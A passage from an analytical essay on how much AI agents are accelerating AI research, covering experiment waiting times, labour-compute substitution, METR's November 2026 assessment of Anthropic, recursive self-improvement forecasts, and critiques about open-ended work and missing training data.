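Here w is the share of the original time spent on unavoidable waiting, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a ten-day research cycle has three days of waiting for training runs and seven days of other work, so w is 0.3. If AI does the other work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.7 days and the whole cycle takes 3.7. The speed-up is 2.7, and waiting fills 81% of the new cycle. Even if the other work took no time, the three days of waiting would limit the speed-up to about 3.3. The limit would be 20 with 5% waiting and 1.7 with 60%.

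But researchers can often shorten the wait too. If the three days are three one-day runs in a row, running them at the same time cuts the wait to one day. The cycle then takes 1.7 days, a speed-up of 5.9. This requires three times as many chips at once and works only if no run depends on another's result.

Smaller proxy experiments can save more time, but only if they give the right answer. If each run uses 1/24 of the computing, it takes an hour on the same chips. This shortens the cycle to about 0.8 days, a 12-fold speed-up.

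An agent could also partly make up for slow feedback by choosing experiments better. If it can predict two of the three results reliably enough to skip those runs, the cycle again takes 1.7 days and uses a third of the computing.

Faster programming can also increase waiting. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that it shifts the bottleneck to hardware and the checking of results. Suppose a company's computers can run 100 experiments a week and its researchers use 60. If their cycles become 2.7 times as fast, they will want to run 162. Output rises only 1.7-fold, to 100, and the other 62 experiments wait in a queue that more agents would only lengthen.

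Amdahl's law describes how quickly one chain of experiments can proceed when each depends on the last. Agents can work on other projects while they wait, so the number of chains a company can pursue depends mainly on how much computing power it has. The largest training runs limit both the speed of a chain and the number of chains, because they take a long time and use a lot of computing power. If each new generation of models needs a 90-day run that must finish before the next begins, a company can train only about four generations a year, however clever its agents are. It can still improve an existing model between those runs with further training.

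Outsiders don't know how much of a laboratory's research time is spent waiting. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and how computing is divided between uses. Those records would help show whether queues or people limit the work.

### Whether labour can replace computing

Economists describe the same problem with a formula in which labour and computing jointly produce research:

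output = (a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × computing^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

Labour includes the work of AI agents, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, just as a second driver adds nothing to a lorry that needs only one. At an elasticity above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing.

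When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches a limit that only more computing can raise. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and with computing held fixed the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with w equal to 1 − a. The table shows the factor by which output rises when a is 0.7 and computing is fixed.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Limit |
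|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 31 | 123 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 126 | None |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 503 | None |

Doubling labour gives almost the same result in every row, but multiplying it by a thousand gives very different results. It is therefore hard to tell from ordinary hiring data which row applies to a company with millions of agents.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got two conflicting answers. When they used each company's total research computing, the elasticity was well above 1, which would allow labour to replace computing. It was close to zero when they accounted for the growth of leading models, which meant the same computing could run fewer full-size experiments.

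The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. The evidence on proxy experiments suggests that the answer depends on the idea being tested. Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size, but the advantage of transformers grew with size.

Forethought offers several replies to the argument that limited computing power will hold back automated research. It argues that estimates from periods when labour grew modestly are weak evidence about what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold. As the largest training runs have grown, each company has been able to run fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithms have kept improving. Better algorithms also let researchers train more models of a given ability on the same chips, so they can run more experiments without buying hardware.

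That last reply works for experiments that need a model with a certain level of ability. It doesn't work for ideas whose value depends on how much computing power is used, because testing them at full scale still occupies the company's whole cluster. Davidson accepts that this could be a serious limit. If much of past progress came from methods that work only at new scales, progress could be much slower once the scale stops growing.

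The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, treats research taste separately from the number of experiments a company can run. Coding labour and computing together determine that number, and extra coding labour helps only up to a point. Research taste multiplies the value of each experiment. If computing limits a company to 3.3 times as many experiments as before, but better taste makes the average experiment three times as valuable, research goes about ten times as fast.

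The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. AI models already predict the results of short experiments fairly well, but there is much less evidence that they can choose important problems. A METR researcher has published a simpler version of the forecasting model (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, the debate relied mostly on such models and on economic data from before agents did much research. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on internal data from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

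METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

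The result depends on the method, with other reasonable analyses of the scores giving between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". So the acceleration began while people were still doing essential parts of the work.

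*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding probably matters most to the argument about slow research feedback, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted evidence, including details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up competitors.

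Anthropic's public account was more cautious. The company said in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the unpublished version, the company said the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

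### What twice the pace implies

If AI caused the doubling, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that computing. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

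Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights on labour and computing, so output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore require labour to become four to nine times as productive. After months of faster progress, the gain would have to be larger, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates the current gain at tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

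Such self-reports deserve some caution. In METR's trial of early-2025 models, experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a demanding standard for such claims: a fourfold gain must be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Its author thought at the time that such a gain was very unlikely. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred a gain of more than twofold from Anthropic's statement that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day, but other METR researchers disagreed.

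Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks. If research needed labour and computing in nearly fixed proportions, faster labour alone would have made little difference. But the limit on gains from labour could be close. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.7 on labour, a 2.5-fold improvement requires 7 times as much labour, a threefold improvement requires 21 times as much, and no amount of labour can produce more than a 3.3-fold improvement. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its overall pace while using up most of the gain available from labour.

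Davidson's argument also assumes that computing for research didn't speed up as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that it probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

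To make software progress three times as fast, the company needs 7.4 times as much labour if its research computing stays the same, but only 4.2 times as much if that computing doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once he allows for this growth in computing.

METR's confidence about training computing doesn't establish how much computing Anthropic used for experiments, because experiments can use chips that never contribute to a finished model. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went to experiments. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic had more labour and more computing, so the assessment is weaker evidence that labour can replace computing.

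The acceleration may instead have come from RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of forum posts, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April of that year. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, by about the same factor. If RL had doubled the pace of the leading models and AI agents had then doubled it again, those models should now be improving at four times the original pace.

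On this reading, the doubling shows that Anthropic had learned to use RL well. It would be good evidence that training can get enough feedback, but weak evidence about how fast automated research can go. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI, for reasons that are redacted.

Several explanations fit the public scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data matched quite well with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from a larger model might not happen again, whereas the effect of a lasting increase in the rate would keep growing.

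### When faster research keeps getting faster

An intelligence explosion requires more than a one-time doubling. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing, improvements in AI have to raise the pace of research faster than the research needed for each further improvement grows. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and also doubles the labour AI can supply. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, twice the labour produces only 1.46 times as much research, so each doubling takes about 2% longer than the last. If each doubling of efficiency tripled the useful labour instead, research would rise 1.83-fold and each doubling would take 18% less time than the last. After ten doublings, the next would take about a seventh as long as the first.

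Small changes in these assumptions can therefore make the difference between a slight slowdown and an explosion. Davidson divides the loop into three steps: how much useful labour better models provide, how much research that labour produces, and how much that research improves the models. After METR's assessment, he became much more optimistic about the labour step. He revised his view of the other two only slightly, because computing power could still become a bottleneck and most of the acceleration probably came from labour.

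He concludes that an explosion could "still go either way". Even without one, he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks society couldn't handle. Cotra shows that a simple extrapolation, in which acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also finds a very short timeline plausible and estimates that the current speed-up is several months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Both forecasts hold only if no new bottleneck, such as a queue for large experiments, appears at higher speeds.

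### Work that benchmarks leave out

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and critics doubt that progress on them will lead to automated research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. They have begun testing agents on long, messy projects, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

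This is direct evidence that the gap is large, but not that it is growing. Rejection at one point in time doesn't show how fast agents are improving. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. OpenAI's internal success rates suggest that agents are also improving quickly on messier work, though from a much lower level.

The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that agents can speed up research even if they can't write a good paper alone. Much AI research aims at results that a program can measure, such as a lower loss or faster training, and people can still choose the questions. METR found this kind of acceleration at a company where people still did important parts of the work.

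But people's decisions then take up part of every research cycle, and faster agents don't shorten that part. If 30% of the original cycle is waiting for experiments and another 10% is people making decisions, faster agents can't make the cycle more than 2.5 times as fast. So Kapoor and colleagues could accept METR's doubling and still doubt that it will become a tenfold increase.

They also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. Drug discovery could get much faster while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask whether simulated testing and regulatory reform could shorten them.

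### Skills that AI research may not provide

Even a very fast research programme might produce AI that is excellent at AI research and poor at much else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies have no suitable practice material for most work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. On this view, AI systems that improve themselves against benchmarks inside a data centre would appear to approach superintelligence while mainly getting better at benchmarks.

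Reed thinks programming is an exception because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice. For example, he says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but doesn't play it especially well. He suggests that learning to predict a politician's biography would similarly do little to teach a model how to win an election.

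Reed argues that even if better algorithms let models learn from much less data, they will achieve nothing where there is no relevant data. He also doubts that simulation can supply that data, because much of the information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can tell from existing records how customers will respond to a product they have never seen. Reed prepares for weeks before each 12-hour game of Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game, and finds that his plans become useless within minutes of meeting other players.

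A stronger response is that AI could learn on the job. Automated researchers might develop a method that lets a model master an unfamiliar task after a few real attempts, so it wouldn't need to practise everything in advance. Reed doubts that these researchers could identify the best method without testing the options on a wide range of real problems.

This objection seems too strong. Researchers can test learning methods on programming languages, games and scientific data that a model has never encountered, and much of that feedback is fast. A method that works across many such tasks could well help with unfamiliar jobs outside the laboratory. It would be less well tested on work where other people adapt to the model's behaviour, or where the consequences of a decision appear only after a year.

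Leading AI companies also differ from the isolated data centres in Reed's argument because they already have many users. Cursor has shown that a company can turn users' reactions to small pieces of work into a new model every few hours. Reed could fairly reply that this is the deployment he considers necessary. Such deployment provides plenty of quick reactions, but a company that wants its model to learn how to run a factory or a clinical trial must still find a customer willing to let the model try, and then wait for the result.
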